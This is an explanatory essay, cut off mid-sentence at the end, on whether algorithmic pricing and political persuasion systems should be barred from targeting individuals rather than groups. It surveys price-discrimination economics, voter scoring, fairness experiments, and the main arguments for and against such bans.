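# Should AI pricing and persuasion systems be barred from targeting individuals rather than groups?

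## How sellers and campaigners target groups and single people

Targeting means giving people different prices or messages according to what a seller or campaigner knows about them. Shops have long done it with student discounts, and political parties with mailings to their own members. Software now lets them tailor a price or message to one person. Lawmakers in several American cities and states are considering whether to ban targeting individuals while still allowing the older practices.

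If an online shop takes ten per cent off laptops for anyone with a student card, a student pays what every other student pays, and the shop only needs to know that she has the card. But online shops can often see more. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, list some of it: whether she came from a competitor's website, whether her internet address places her in a rich or a poor neighbourhood, whether she uses an Apple or a Windows machine, and what she bought before. A shop that feeds these details into a pricing program can set a price for her, and another student may see a different one.

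Campaigns have similarly moved from targeting groups of voters to targeting individuals. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes how they used to judge a voter's likely support mainly from party affiliation and the past results of the voter's precinct, a small voting district. A registered Democrat in a Democratic precinct would get the same letter as the Democrats next door. Campaigns now buy or build scores for each voter, and Nickerson and Rogers date the sharp rise in their use to the years after 2004. Harvard D3's *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections* explains how analytics companies produce these scores. Every week the companies survey thousands of people on the voter file, the list of voters that campaigns work from, and ask whether they will vote and for whom. They also run a randomised trial to see whether hearing a candidate's position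 on an issue changes respondents' support. They then train statistical models on the answers and score everyone else on the file for turnout, support and persuasion. A campaign can use these scores to write to one Democrat on a street and skip the others.

A segment is a set of people to whom a system gives the same price or message. Group targeting gives one price or message to a segment of many people, while individual targeting chooses a price or message for one person from data about that person. Personalised pricing, which US lawmakers often call surveillance pricing, is individual targeting applied to prices. Microtargeting means choosing messages for people by combining several of their traits, and each message may go to one person or many. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, for instance, defines the term to cover both campaigns that pick out specific people by home address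 or phone number and campaigns that target whole groups by religion or postcode.

### The three degrees of price discrimination

Economists call the pricing side of this targeting price discrimination, which they use as a neutral term. In his survey *Price Discrimination*, Varian (1987) prefers the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when similar goods sell at prices that stand in different ratios to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Stigler's example is a book that sells for $15 in hardcover and $5 in paperback, a gap that the cost of the binding cannot explain. The simpler definition, charging different people different prices for the same good, is too broad because a higher price may only reflect a longer delivery.

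In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou sorted price discrimination into three degrees. Two terms help explain them. A person's willingness to pay is the highest price that person would pay. Consumer surplus is buyers' total willingness to pay minus what they actually paid.

Under first-degree price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay for each unit, leaving no consumer surplus. No seller does this in practice, because none knows exactly how much each buyer would pay. Haggling is the closest everyday practice, and Varian treats haggling over aircraft, refrigerators and stereos as a vestige of attempts at first-degree discrimination.

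Under second-degree discrimination, the price per unit depends on how much a person buys, and everyone faces the same list of prices. Cinema popcorn usually costs less per gram in the large box. The cinema needs no information about its customers here, because they sort themselves by choosing a size. (This is the modern textbook meaning. Pigou had in mind a cruder version of the first degree, in which the seller has a short ladder of prices and sells each unit at the highest rung that its buyer will accept.)

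Under third-degree discrimination, a seller charges different prices to groups it can tell apart by some visible mark. Student and child discounts are the standard cases. *A Taxonomy of Monopolistic Pricing* (2008) opens with examples from bus fares. A student who shows a card pays less than other passengers, which is third-degree discrimination, and anyone who buys a bundle of tickets pays less per trip, which is second-degree.

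*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) classifies personalised pricing as an "extreme form" of third-degree price discrimination, which charges different groups different prices, with very many, very small groups. Much of the public debate instead treats it as first-degree price discrimination, which charges each buyer the most they are willing to pay. The paper's reason is that a person's decision to buy depends partly on things that no data set records, however often the seller observes that person, so the seller can get closer and closer to each buyer's willingness to pay without reaching it. The two views differ less than they seem to because, as Pigou had already observed, the third degree comes to resemble the first as the number of groups grows. The economics changes gradually as the groups shrink, and a law that forbids individual targeting has to set a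 boundary somewhere along the way.

Price discrimination of any degree requires three conditions. The seller must be able to tell customers apart, have enough market power to charge more than marginal cost, and be able to stop people who buy cheaply from reselling to people who would pay more. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius think online sellers often meet all three. These sellers can tell customers apart with increasing precision, some large platforms have a strong market position, and a traveller usually cannot resell a plane ticket or a hotel room.

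### How a program chooses a price

Ikeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *Robust personalized pricing under uncertainty of purchase probabilities*, split the job into two phases. In the forecasting phase, a model takes what the seller knows about a customer, a list of facts that they write as x, and estimates the probability that this customer will buy at each of several candidate prices. In the optimisation phase, a program compares the candidates and keeps the one with the best expected result. Ikeda and colleagues maximise revenue in their basic version. Dubé and Misra subtract the cost of supply and maximise profit, which gives the rule in its most useful form:

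*chosen price for x = the price p that maximises (p − cost) × (chance of buying at p, given x)*

As the price rises, the first bracket grows and the chance of buying falls, so the best price usually lies in the middle. In a made-up case, an item costs a shop $20, and the shop is considering prices of $40, $50 and $60. Half of its visitors are bargain hunters who arrive from a price-comparison site, and half are regulars who never look elsewhere.

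| Price | Profit per sale | Bargain hunter: chance of buying | Bargain hunter: expected profit | Regular: chance of buying | Regular: expected profit | Average visitor: expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 50% | **$10.00** | 60% | $12.00 | $11.00 |
| $50 | $30 | 30% | $9.00 | 55% | $16.50 | **$12.75** |
| $60 | $40 | 15% | $6.00 | 45% | **$18.00** | $12.00 |

A shop that cannot tell the two kinds of visitor apart does best by charging everyone a uniform price of $50. A shop that can tell them apart charges the bargain hunter $40 and the regular $60, which raises its average expected profit per visitor from $12.75 to $14. Both shops use the same rule and differ only in x.

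The difference between a group price and an individual one depends on how much customer data the pricing program uses. If it uses only whether the customer is a student, it can produce two prices. Dubé and Misra calculate that thirty yes-or-no facts give 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations, each of which could have its own price. Few sellers have that many customers, so most combinations would describe one person or nobody. Two people whose data are identical would still pay the same price. The data can include inferred traits, which a model estimates from behaviour or text, as well as facts that customers declare.

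Past sales are a poor basis for estimating how likely a customer is to buy at a given price. A shop that has only ever charged $50 has no record of what people do at $60. If a shop charged its keenest customers more, its records will suggest that high prices do not put people off, which is true of those customers but perhaps of nobody else. Dubé and Misra avoided this problem with an experiment at ZipRecruiter, which charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. They showed new business customers randomly chosen fees, so any difference in how often they signed up came from the fee itself, and trained their model on the results.

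Even then the estimates contain errors, and a program that uses them uncorrected tends to pick prices where the model is too optimistic. Ikeda and colleagues deal with this by retraining the model many times on random resamples of the data and measuring how much each estimate changes. They then look for the prices that would earn the most in the worst case, assuming that only a limited number of customers' estimates can be too high at once.

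### How a campaign chooses a message

To turn the pricing rule into a rule for messages, replace the candidate prices with candidate messages and profit with persuasive effect:

*chosen message for x = the message m with the largest estimated effect on people with data x*

The effect of m is the difference between how people with data x respond after seeing it and how they would have responded without it. For turnout, the response is whether they vote. For opinions, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the shift in percentage points (pp). It is harder for a campaign to estimate how much one letter changes a person's mind than for a shop to estimate how likely a person is to buy at a given price, because the campaign never sees the same person both with and without the letter. Randomised trials estimate the average effect, and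 a model then estimates how the effect varies with x.

A well-known trial of turnout letters illustrates the whole procedure. During the 2006 US primary elections, Gerber and colleagues sent some of 180,002 households one of four letters and sent a control group nothing. One letter told people to do their civic duty, and another told them that someone was monitoring whether they voted. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (2023) uses the data to choose which letter, if any, each household should get. Here x contains age, gender, household size and six yes-or-no entries for whether the person voted in the primary and general elections of 2000, 2002 and 2004. Those six entries alone allow 64 voting histories. Because some letters are more intrusive than others, the analysis assigns each a number of "intrusion units" and plots how much turnout a campaign could gain at each level of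 intrusion it is willing to impose. A rule that picks among several letters seems to do better on these curves than one that only decides who gets a particular letter.

Health campaigners can use the same method. In *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022), an experiment on misinformation, a learned policy assigned each participant the treatment with the best predicted result for someone like them. The evaluation covered 10,531 users. Users the policy assigned to an "accuracy nudge" were on average more digitally literate, and less likely to be men, than those it assigned to "Facebook tips".

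In both studies, the policy chose from a short list of messages that people had written in advance, so thousands of recipients got each message no matter how detailed x was. A language model can write a new message for every x.

### Other reasons why two people see different prices

Prices can differ between customers without any individual targeting, and arguments about a ban often confuse the two. The most common confusion is with dynamic pricing, in which prices change with time, supply or demand. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says that a dynamic price fluctuates but everyone gets the same one, while personalised prices differ between people for the same product at the same time. In the formula, a dynamic price depends on the state of the market and not on x. These terms are not used consistently, though.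 Varian's examples of third-degree discrimination include different prices on different days of the week, and Maryland's statute uses "dynamic pricing" to mean personalised pricing.

A price based on market conditions can look the same to a buyer as one based on that buyer's own behaviour. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes ride-hailing fares that depend on the length of the trip, current supply and demand, and the wait for a pickup. It then considers a platform that also uses a rider's earlier choices to predict how much that rider would pay for a shorter wait. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius give an airline example in which a traveller returns to a website and finds that the fare has risen, either because the plane is filling (dynamic pricing) or because the airline recorded the earlier visit and concluded that this customer is serious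 about buying (personalised pricing).

In a random price test, the seller shows different prices to different people at the same time, but chance decides who sees which, so the price doesn't depend on anything about the person. In an early example, some Amazon customers found that the price of a DVD fell when they deleted their cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser. It looked as though Amazon was charging existing customers more. Amazon replied that it had been testing prices and had not adjusted them to customers' demographic profiles, and it refunded the customers affected. Such a test is not individual targeting, but it can supply the data for it, as the ZipRecruiter experiment shows.

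Finally, some prices vary from person to person because the cost does. The *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, gives insurance and credit as examples, since the price of a policy or a loan has to reflect the individual customer's risk. In the formula, x changes the cost as well as the chance of buying. By Stigler's definition, a premium that only reflects cost is not price discrimination, even if the insurer calculates it for one person. A law that banned every price based on personal data would still prohibit that premium.

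### Three positions

Some people want to bar individual targeting and leave group targeting legal. The New York City Council took roughly this course on prices in November 2026, when it passed a ban on surveillance pricing and sent it to the mayor. Others would allow individual targeting, either freely or on condition that sellers disclose it. The technology trade association CCIA might prefer to allow it freely, since it views personalised prices as mostly discounts for price-sensitive and often poorer shoppers. The FTC proposes requiring disclosure in markets where customers expect one price for all. A third camp would regulate something other than the size of the audience, such as the data a system uses or the purpose it serves. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius point in this direction when they argue that European data-protection law already obliges sellers to get a customer's consent before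 personalising a price.

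## The case for barring individual targeting

Consumer and privacy groups make most of the case against individual prices, and some legal scholars and philosophers make a related case against individually targeted messages. The consumer and privacy organisations rarely ask for a ban on individual targeting alone. Consumer Reports' *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes a California bill that this nonprofit product-testing organisation co-sponsors. The bill would prohibit customised prices for "individuals or groups of individuals" based on personal information, and it exempts some openly offered discounts. This raises the question of whether each argument below applies to individual targeting in particular or equally to secret group targeting.

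### Charging people more because they need something

1. It is wrong to charge people more because they are desperate or have nowhere else to go.
2. Data about one person can show a seller when that person is in such a position.
3. A program that sets prices by willingness to pay will then raise the price, because people in need will pay more.

So sellers should not let programs set prices this way.

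The FTC's draft policy of August 2026 gives hypothetical cases. A ride-hailing company charges a passenger more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggest a life-threatening emergency. A hotel charges a guest more because it infers that she is travelling to a funeral. A grocer charges a delivery customer more for milk because several children live in the household. The FTC objects to these prices when the seller does not adequately disclose them, and takes no position on whether some would be unfair even with full disclosure. The exploitation argument also applies to disclosed prices, since a passenger having a heart attack is no better off for knowing why the fare is high.

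There is little public evidence that companies do this. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the New York City Council relied on a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Uber has faced the same allegation. It says low batteries and high fares are merely correlated, according to *Written Testimony of Dr. Lindsay Owens, Ph.D* (Owens, 2026).

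The main objection is that willingness to pay depends on money as well as need, so a program may also lower prices for people who have little to spend. The tech trade association NetChoice warned in its *Testimony in Opposition to NYC Int. 891* (2026) that the city's ban would also cover personalised discounts that make groceries affordable. The Sling's *The Perils of Personalized Pricing* replies that someone who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs gains nothing by buying them at that price. But that holds only if the seller charges exactly the buyer's limit, and real sellers do not. In the made-up shop of the previous section, bargain hunters who would have bought at the uniform price anyway save $10.

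A better reply is that under a single price, the shoppers who would walk away keep the price down for everyone. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, makes this point in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026). In the made-up shop, the regulars avoid the $60 price only as long as the shop cannot tell them from the bargain hunters. People in urgent need also depend on other customers being willing to leave. The size of these gains and losses in real markets is a matter for field studies.

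The argument also applies to groups, though. A grocer that charged every household with several children the same higher price for milk would be targeting a group of many thousands. A hospital car park that charges every visitor a high price exploits need without using any personal data. Individual data matter mainly because they reveal needs that a seller could not otherwise see. For example, a hotel might not know that a guest is bereaved without data about her.

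### Prices that shoppers cannot compare

A student discount is public. Anyone can see who qualifies, a student whom the shop turns away can complain, and apprentices can argue that the shop should include them too. The second argument starts from this:

1. Shoppers protect themselves by comparing prices with other people and by disputing the rule behind a price.
2. They can do both when a shop publishes a group discount.
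3. They can do neither with an individual price, because nobody else sees it and the shop states no rule.

So individual prices take away a protection that published group prices leave in place.

Owens, who heads the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, says that online shoppers are isolated from each other and would have to compare prices across users, devices and locations at once to notice the practice. Consumer Reports describes a journalist who looked up the same Manhattan hotel room while varying his operating system, browser, cookies and apparent location. When he appeared to be in Phoenix or Kansas City instead of the San Francisco Bay Area, the price fell by more than $200 a night in one instance and more than $511 in another.

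Hepner adds that shoppers lose the idea of a going price. If a shop tells one customer that the going price is $15 while others pay between $12 and $18, that customer is misled. The lack of a going price also makes laws against fake discounts hard to apply. In Massachusetts, a seller who advertises a discount is safe if it charged the higher comparison price on at least 40% of sales in the previous six months. If every customer pays a different price, there may be no price that meets this test.

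A buyer who haggles knows that the price is open and can push back, but a shopper who sees a price on a website reasonably expects, as the FTC puts it, that it will be no different for "their friends or neighbors". This difference is a reply to an objection based on Owens's own history. Buyers and sellers haggled for thousands of years, and fixed prices only appeared in the nineteenth century, partly because Quakers thought haggling unfair. The objection is that one price for all can hardly be a condition of fair trade if most trade in history did without it.

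Sellers could correct that expectation by disclosing that a price is personal. *Surveillance Pricing*, a guide by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, notes that New York State already requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm set a price using their personal data. But the notice doesn't tell customers what anyone else paid or how to qualify for a lower price.

Secret group prices are just as hard to check as individual ones, and in one way harder. If the hotel site charged everyone in San Francisco the same high price, a traveller who asked her neighbour would hear the same figure and suspect nothing. Hepner's proposal addresses this by prohibiting the use of personal information to set prices for either individuals or groups. It exempts publicly advertised discounts for broadly recognised groups, such as students, pensioners and veterans, as well as loyalty schemes that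 offer every member equal terms.

The comparability argument therefore supports barring individual prices set by unpublished rules, but not those set by published ones. For example, a shop could advertise a dollar off for every previous purchase, up to ten. Each customer's price would depend on their own record, but anyone could check the calculation.

### What people think is fair

In experiments, people rate individual prices as less fair than group prices, but the gap is small. Priester, Robbert and Roth (2020), in *A special price just for you*, asked 91 students to imagine that they had bought a digital film for about €14 and then learned what their friends had paid. In one version, the seller set an individual price using the buyer's GPS data from a holiday abroad, and two friends each paid about €3 less. In the other, the seller charged by place of residence, so a friend in the same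 country paid the same and a friend across the border paid €3 less. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, students rated the individual price 2.54 on average and the group price 3.07.

A second experiment, with 257 people recruited through social networks, added prices based on purchase history. Individual prices scored 2.72 and segment prices 2.99. In each experiment, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 8% of the time if people had no preference, so neither result meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. All four scores are below the scale's midpoint of 4, so people disliked paying more than a friend under either system.

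There is a problem with the design, too. Participants with an individual price always found that both comparisons had paid less, while those with a segment price always found someone who had paid the same. The ratings may partly reflect being the only one who paid extra. (A supporter of a ban could answer that individual pricing does exactly this to the people it overcharges.)

Fairness ratings depended more clearly on the kind of data used than on whether prices targeted individuals or segments. Prices based on location scored 2.62 for fairness and prices based on purchase history scored 3.10, a statistically significant difference. Only participants with strong privacy concerns rated individual prices significantly less fair than segment prices. Priester and colleagues also review a study of group prices by Wu and colleagues (2012), in which student and senior discounts got the highest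 fairness ratings and prices based on where people live got the lowest.

In three online experiments, *Seeking the perfect price* (2022) found negative reactions to personalised pricing even among customers who got the better deal.

Polls show broad opposition to surveillance pricing. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports that 80% of voters want every customer to pay the same price for the same item, 76% support ending surveillance pricing, and 72% would accept smaller discounts on average to get equal prices. Groundwork campaigns for a ban, and the answers depend on how a pollster describes the practice. *Is your store spying on you in order to change the price* reports that, in the same survey, support for personalised discounts through loyalty programmes fell from 83% to 51% after respondents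 learned that companies use personal data to decide who gets them.

Consumer Reports' polling suggests that people object to the use of personal data more than to individual prices themselves. In its January 2025 survey, which EPIC cites, 76% of Americans opposed loyalty discounts based partly on traits such as age, income or where a person lives. A company could use any of these traits to set prices for a large group.

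### Messages that escape public rebuttal

The third argument concerns persuasion, especially in politics. Suppose a candidate writes to a tenant promising to cap rents, and to the tenant's landlord promising to leave them alone.

1. Rivals and journalists expose false claims and contradictory promises by answering them in public.
2. They can only answer messages that they have seen.
3. Only the recipient sees a message composed for one person.

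So individual messages let campaigns avoid the scrutiny that mass messages receive.

Group mailings can also be private, but one leaked copy reveals what the whole group was told. Suppose one recipient in a thousand passes a letter on to a journalist. If a campaign sends the same letter to 5,000 people, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them will do so, and a public reply can then answer the letter all 5,000 received. If the campaign sends 5,000 different letters, an average of five will still reach a journalist, but each reveals only its own contents. The other 4,995 go unanswered unless the leaked letters happen to make the same claims.

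A campaign that uses a language model can write a tailored letter to everyone on the voter file without any staff member reading the letters. Campaigns already target individuals through canvassers, who adapt to each voter and leave no record of the conversation. But canvassers can visit only so many homes in an evening, and any of them can tell a reporter what the campaign told them to say.

The suggestion that campaigns should deposit every message in a public archive is harder to answer. Critics could use software to search it for contradictory promises, and would probably catch the candidate who wrote to both tenant and landlord. A voter who believed her letter may still never hear the rebuttal, but the same is true of ordinary leaflets, so an archive would answer much of this argument without a ban.

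Of the four arguments, this one depends most on audience size. It would support a minimum audience in the thousands, which would bar targeting small segments as well as individuals, because at the same leak rate a letter to 100 people has only a 9.5% chance of reaching a journalist.

### Bypassing a person's judgement

The fourth argument relies on a definition of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion restricts their options, but people usually know when either is happening. People being manipulated do not know and could not easily find out.

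1. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, which is a harm even when some greater benefit justifies it.
2. A system with enough data on one person can learn that person's particular weak points.
3. It can then use them covertly, by choosing what to show that person and when.

So individual targeting gives companies and campaigns a powerful means of manipulation.

Sellers have long relied on mental shortcuts that most people share, such as judging a price against the first figure they see. Calo (2014), a legal scholar, argued that personal data lets them uncover and even trigger an individual consumer's weaknesses. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described detecting when teenagers felt stressed, useless or like failures. Facebook said it never used this to target advertising. Susser and colleagues also cite Cambridge Analytica, a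 political data firm that claimed to fit advertisements to voters' personalities. Neither example shows that such targeting works, which has to be judged from the persuasion experiments.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that manipulation need not take away autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that prompts her to reflect on her goals. She drops several old friends to train for a triathlon and endorses the decision on reflection, so she seems autonomous. Yet the app's influence over her life also seems manipulative. They conclude that researchers have to test whether online technology reduces autonomy, and cannot assume it does because the technology is called manipulative.

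Supporters of a ban can accept that conclusion and still argue that covert influence often bypasses judgement. The example is also a weak one against Susser and colleagues. Cordula knows the app is trying to change her and uses it for that reason, so it hardly counts as manipulation by their definition.

However, Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation covers some influence on groups. They think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers when it puts healthier food at eye level, although everyone sees the same shelf. A letter that openly explains why it is addressed to one voter, and gives her reasons, would be persuasion. Taken alone, the argument therefore favours a rule against covert exploitation, whatever the size of the audience.

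Fewer people can notice individual targeting than group targeting. Shoppers can learn to distrust a price that ends in 99, and a regulator can inspect a shelf that everyone walks past. But if a system detects that one man spends carelessly after arguments with his brother, nobody else will see the pattern, and he may not have noticed it himself.

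## The case for allowing individual targeting

Most defenders of individual targeting are economists or trade bodies, and most write about prices. Zhang (2026) put the economists' case to a US Senate subcommittee in August 2026, in *Written Testimony of Dr. Z. John Zhang*. Zhang teaches pricing at the Wharton business school and considers "surveillance pricing" a misleading and prejudicial label. CCIA makes a similar case for the technology industry. Its members include Amazon and Google, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

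### Lower prices for buyers with less to spend

Zhang begins with the sales that a uniform price prevents. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, a firm earns the most by charging everyone $5, and one shopper would pay at most $4. She doesn't buy it, although selling to her at any price between $2 and $4 would leave both her and the firm better off. Richer people tend to care less about price, so a uniform price often suits them and shuts out poorer people. A firm that can tell which shoppers will pay $5 can keep charging them that and offer her a lower price.

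CCIA's *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* (2025) gives the example of a single mother ordering groceries. Her shopping app has data showing that she lives in a poorer area, has bought no protein for two weeks, and responds to 25% discounts but not to 10% coupons. The app discounts chicken just enough for her to buy it, and a higher price charged to a well-paid professional covers part of the discount.

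The best-known objection, which Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer make in The Sling, is that a buyer who pays her exact limit gains nothing. CCIA's *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026) answers that a shop has only a rough estimate of that limit, and that a slightly low guess loses it a few cents while a slightly high one loses it the sale. Many shops therefore price below their best guess.

In a made-up case, eggs cost a grocer $2.30, and its model estimates that a shopper would pay up to $3.00, though the true figure is equally likely to be $2.80, $3.00 or $3.20. At $3.00 the grocer makes 70 cents but sells only two times out of three, which averages 47 cents. At $2.80 it always sells and makes 50 cents, so it charges $2.80 and the shopper gains 20 cents on average. She gains only because the grocer is unsure. If better data narrowed the possibilities to $2.95, $3.00 and $3.05, the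 grocer would charge $2.95 and she would gain 5 cents on average, so CCIA's answer gets weaker as pricing models improve.

Price sensitivity is an imperfect guide to income. A poor shopper without a car may accept a high price at the only shop she can reach, while a rich shopper with time to compare prices gets the discount. The Law and Political Economy Project, a network of legal scholars, notes that Staples and Target have experimented with charging customers more when they were close to the store and far from its competitors.

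Zhang and CCIA compare individual prices with one price for everybody, but a ban on only individual targeting would leave group discounts in place. Some of Zhang's examples need no personal data, such as a cheeseburger that costs less at 2 p.m. than at noon. The Capitol Forum's *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing* makes the same point about matinee tickets and happy hours. Poorer buyers would lose only the savings that individual discounts offer beyond group and time-of-day discounts. Those savings could still matter, because a 2 p.m. discount doesn't help someone who can't leave work, and CCIA's single mother may not qualify for any advertised discount.

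For the same reason, the warning against "blanket restrictions" in *Screening and Segmenting* (Bergemann, Heumann and Wang, 2026) does not settle the question. The paper is a theoretical study of a monopolist that divides its customers into segments, and its warning supports keeping group prices legal as much as it supports allowing individual ones. The paper also finds that under some conditions of supply and demand, any division into segments leaves buyers as a whole worse off.

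People often dislike discounts for the poor even when a shop offers them openly. *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) reports six studies with 3,951 participants, in which many people would pay a cost to leave a shop that introduced a discount for low-income customers, whether the income gap came from luck or merit. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports a survey of about 2,400 Dutch people, a large majority of whom wanted to ban online price discrimination. But respondents disliked some pricing methods that companies have used for decades almost as much. A defender of individual prices can reasonably argue that unpopularity alone is not a reason to single them out for a ban.

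### Rivals who undercut each other

A shop that charges everyone the same price can lose money by cutting it, even if the cut wins new customers. Suppose a grocer makes 50 cents on each box of eggs it sells to 100 regulars, and could win 20 customers from a rival by charging 30 cents less. If it cuts the price for everyone, it gains $4 from the new customers and loses $30 on the regulars, so it leaves the price alone. If it can recognise the rival's customers, it can offer the discount only to them and gain the $4 without losing anything on its regulars. The rival then has to give its own customers a discount to keep them, and can offer discounts to the grocer's regulars in the same way.

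Zhang and Greg Shaffer found in 1995 that shops aiming coupons at each other's customers can end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does what is most profitable for itself, but both earn less and shoppers get bigger discounts. CCIA thinks this helps explain why some firms publicly commit to everyday low prices. It also cites a 2024 paper by Rhodes and Zhou, which found that individual pricing by competing firms can hurt the firms and help buyers in markets where nearly everyone buys, such as groceries.

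All of this depends on customers being able to buy elsewhere. CCIA says that where there are real alternatives, a seller can't raise a customer's price by more than it would cost them to switch. That is a few cents for a driver with three supermarkets nearby, but it may be a bus fare and an hour for someone without a car, and the seller can use personal data to tell them apart. Competition would then protect people who can easily leave, while others could pay more than they do under a uniform price, which stays lower partly because some customers would leave if it rose.

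Zhang replies that personalised pricing could let a firm gain at the expense of all consumers only if the firm were a pure monopoly with perfect information about its customers, and that the right response would be to deal with the monopoly itself. But a seller can harm many of its customers without harming all of them. Competition law also does little for someone whose nearest shop has a local monopoly. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) raises the further problem that rivals may compete less if they use similar algorithms.

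Zhang says that all consumers can gain when markets are competitive and firms have accurate information. CCIA defends individual prices partly by arguing that firms' information is inaccurate. Both can be right, because better information leads rival sellers to make more competitive offers to a customer who can choose among them, but helps a seller charge more when the customer has no alternative. Whether buyers gain therefore depends heavily on how much sellers compete for each of them.

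Zhang cites airlines as evidence. Passengers on the same flight often pay very different fares, yet average US domestic fares have fallen by nearly 40% after inflation in three decades, and the industry made only $28 billion in total net profit between 1979 and 2024. But airlines have mostly varied fares by booking date, ticket conditions and the number of seats left, which is mainly dynamic pricing. CCIA's studies of airlines, ride-hailing surge fares and electricity tariffs are also about dynamic pricing. A well-drafted ban on individual targeting would leave all of these practices legal.

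### Judging people by averages

A student discount goes to a millionaire's daughter at university and not to an apprentice on the minimum wage. Defenders of individual prices can argue that sellers who use group rules like this judge people by the average of a category, and that considering each person's circumstances shows them more respect.

Philosophers have tried to work out what it means to treat people as individuals. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen discuss the case of Muhammad, who applies to college. Parker, the head of admissions, sees from his name that he probably belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate, and throws the application away. Most people think Parker wrongs Muhammad, but philosophers disagree about why.

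Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating someone as an individual as taking account of all the relevant information, statistical or otherwise, that is reasonably available to you. An employer who has an applicant's CV and barely looks at it does not meet this definition. The definition seems to favour individual targeting, because a shop that uses a customer's purchases, location and browsing takes account of more information than one that only checks for a student card.

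Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has turned a particular way of wronging people into a general duty to be careful with evidence. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition also does not specify what the information is for. A fraudster who studies a pensioner's habits for months before approaching her takes account of all the available information but does not treat her with respect.

In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that we can generalise about people and still treat them as individuals, as long as we respect their autonomy. As Munch and Knudsen present his view, we fail to treat someone as an individual when we ignore that it is up to them how they behave. Munch and Knudsen object that a person who is wrongly locked up has lost autonomy, but would hardly complain that the jailer ignored their individuality. On their own account, treating people as individuals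 means taking proper notice of them as agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions.

These two accounts give some support to certain individual prices. A price based on a customer's past purchases depends on things she chose, unlike a price based on her age. But Munch and Knudsen also quote David Wasserman, who objects to reasoning that ignores a person's capacity to diverge "from his associates or from his past". A model that predicts next month's purchases from last month's ignores her capacity to diverge from her past. It also relies on her "associates", since it learned from other customers what her data mean. *Differences That Make a Difference* makes this point about profiling in general, which uses features of groups to predict how one person will behave.

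Treating people as members of a group is often harmless. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, imagines a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store and looks for someone in a uniform, expecting that person to help. She judges a stranger by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong. A student discount seems closer to her case than to Parker's. The apprentice may have a good complaint about being poor and paying more, but it is about who needs the discount, and a shop could address it by offering the discount to apprentices too.

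### Advice, teaching and appeals

The case for individually targeted messages relies mostly on messages that help the person who gets them. A ban on using data about a person to choose that person's messages would, if read literally, stop a pharmacy from reminding a patient that her prescription is about to run out, and stop teaching software from explaining the particular mistake a pupil keeps making. It would also make charities less efficient, because a charity that knows a donor gave $5 last year can ask for $10 instead of $500. The misinformation experiment in Kenya and Nigeria also tailored messages to benefit the people who received them.

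A good cause doesn't make every use of personal data harmless. A charity might notice that a widower gives more around the anniversary of his wife's death and time its letters to match. A clinic's letter might reveal an illness that the patient has kept private to whoever opens it. A ban could exempt messages that people have asked for, which would cover the pharmacy and the pupil but not the charity's letter to the widower. The persuasion experiments address how much would be lost by sending such people a good group message instead.

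### Telling shoppers and letting them choose

Some people who accept individual prices want sellers to disclose them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, recommends clear disclosure, real baseline prices behind advertised discounts, and stronger safeguards for essential goods. In *Consumers Beware*, van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues (2020) write that notices are meant to let shoppers decide whether they are comfortable with the practice and shop elsewhere if not. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that shoppers could delete their cookies if that gets them a better deal, and that shopping elsewhere only works if there is enough competition.

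Many people say they would use their freedom to shop elsewhere. In a poll by Talker Research, 66% of Americans said they would stop shopping at a retailer that had charged them more than someone else because of their personal data.

In experiments, notices about personalised pricing mostly fail to make shoppers aware of it. Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues (2021), in *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*, tested 210 adults in Dublin and 210 in Santiago, Chile. Participants shopped in a simulated online store, with some real purchases, and could buy equivalent items from two retailers on separate tabs. One retailer raised or lowered some of its prices using information participants had revealed in an earlier task. A third of participants saw repeated notices that their personal data had affected the prices, a third saw notices adding that they might be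 paying more or less than other people, and a third saw no notices.

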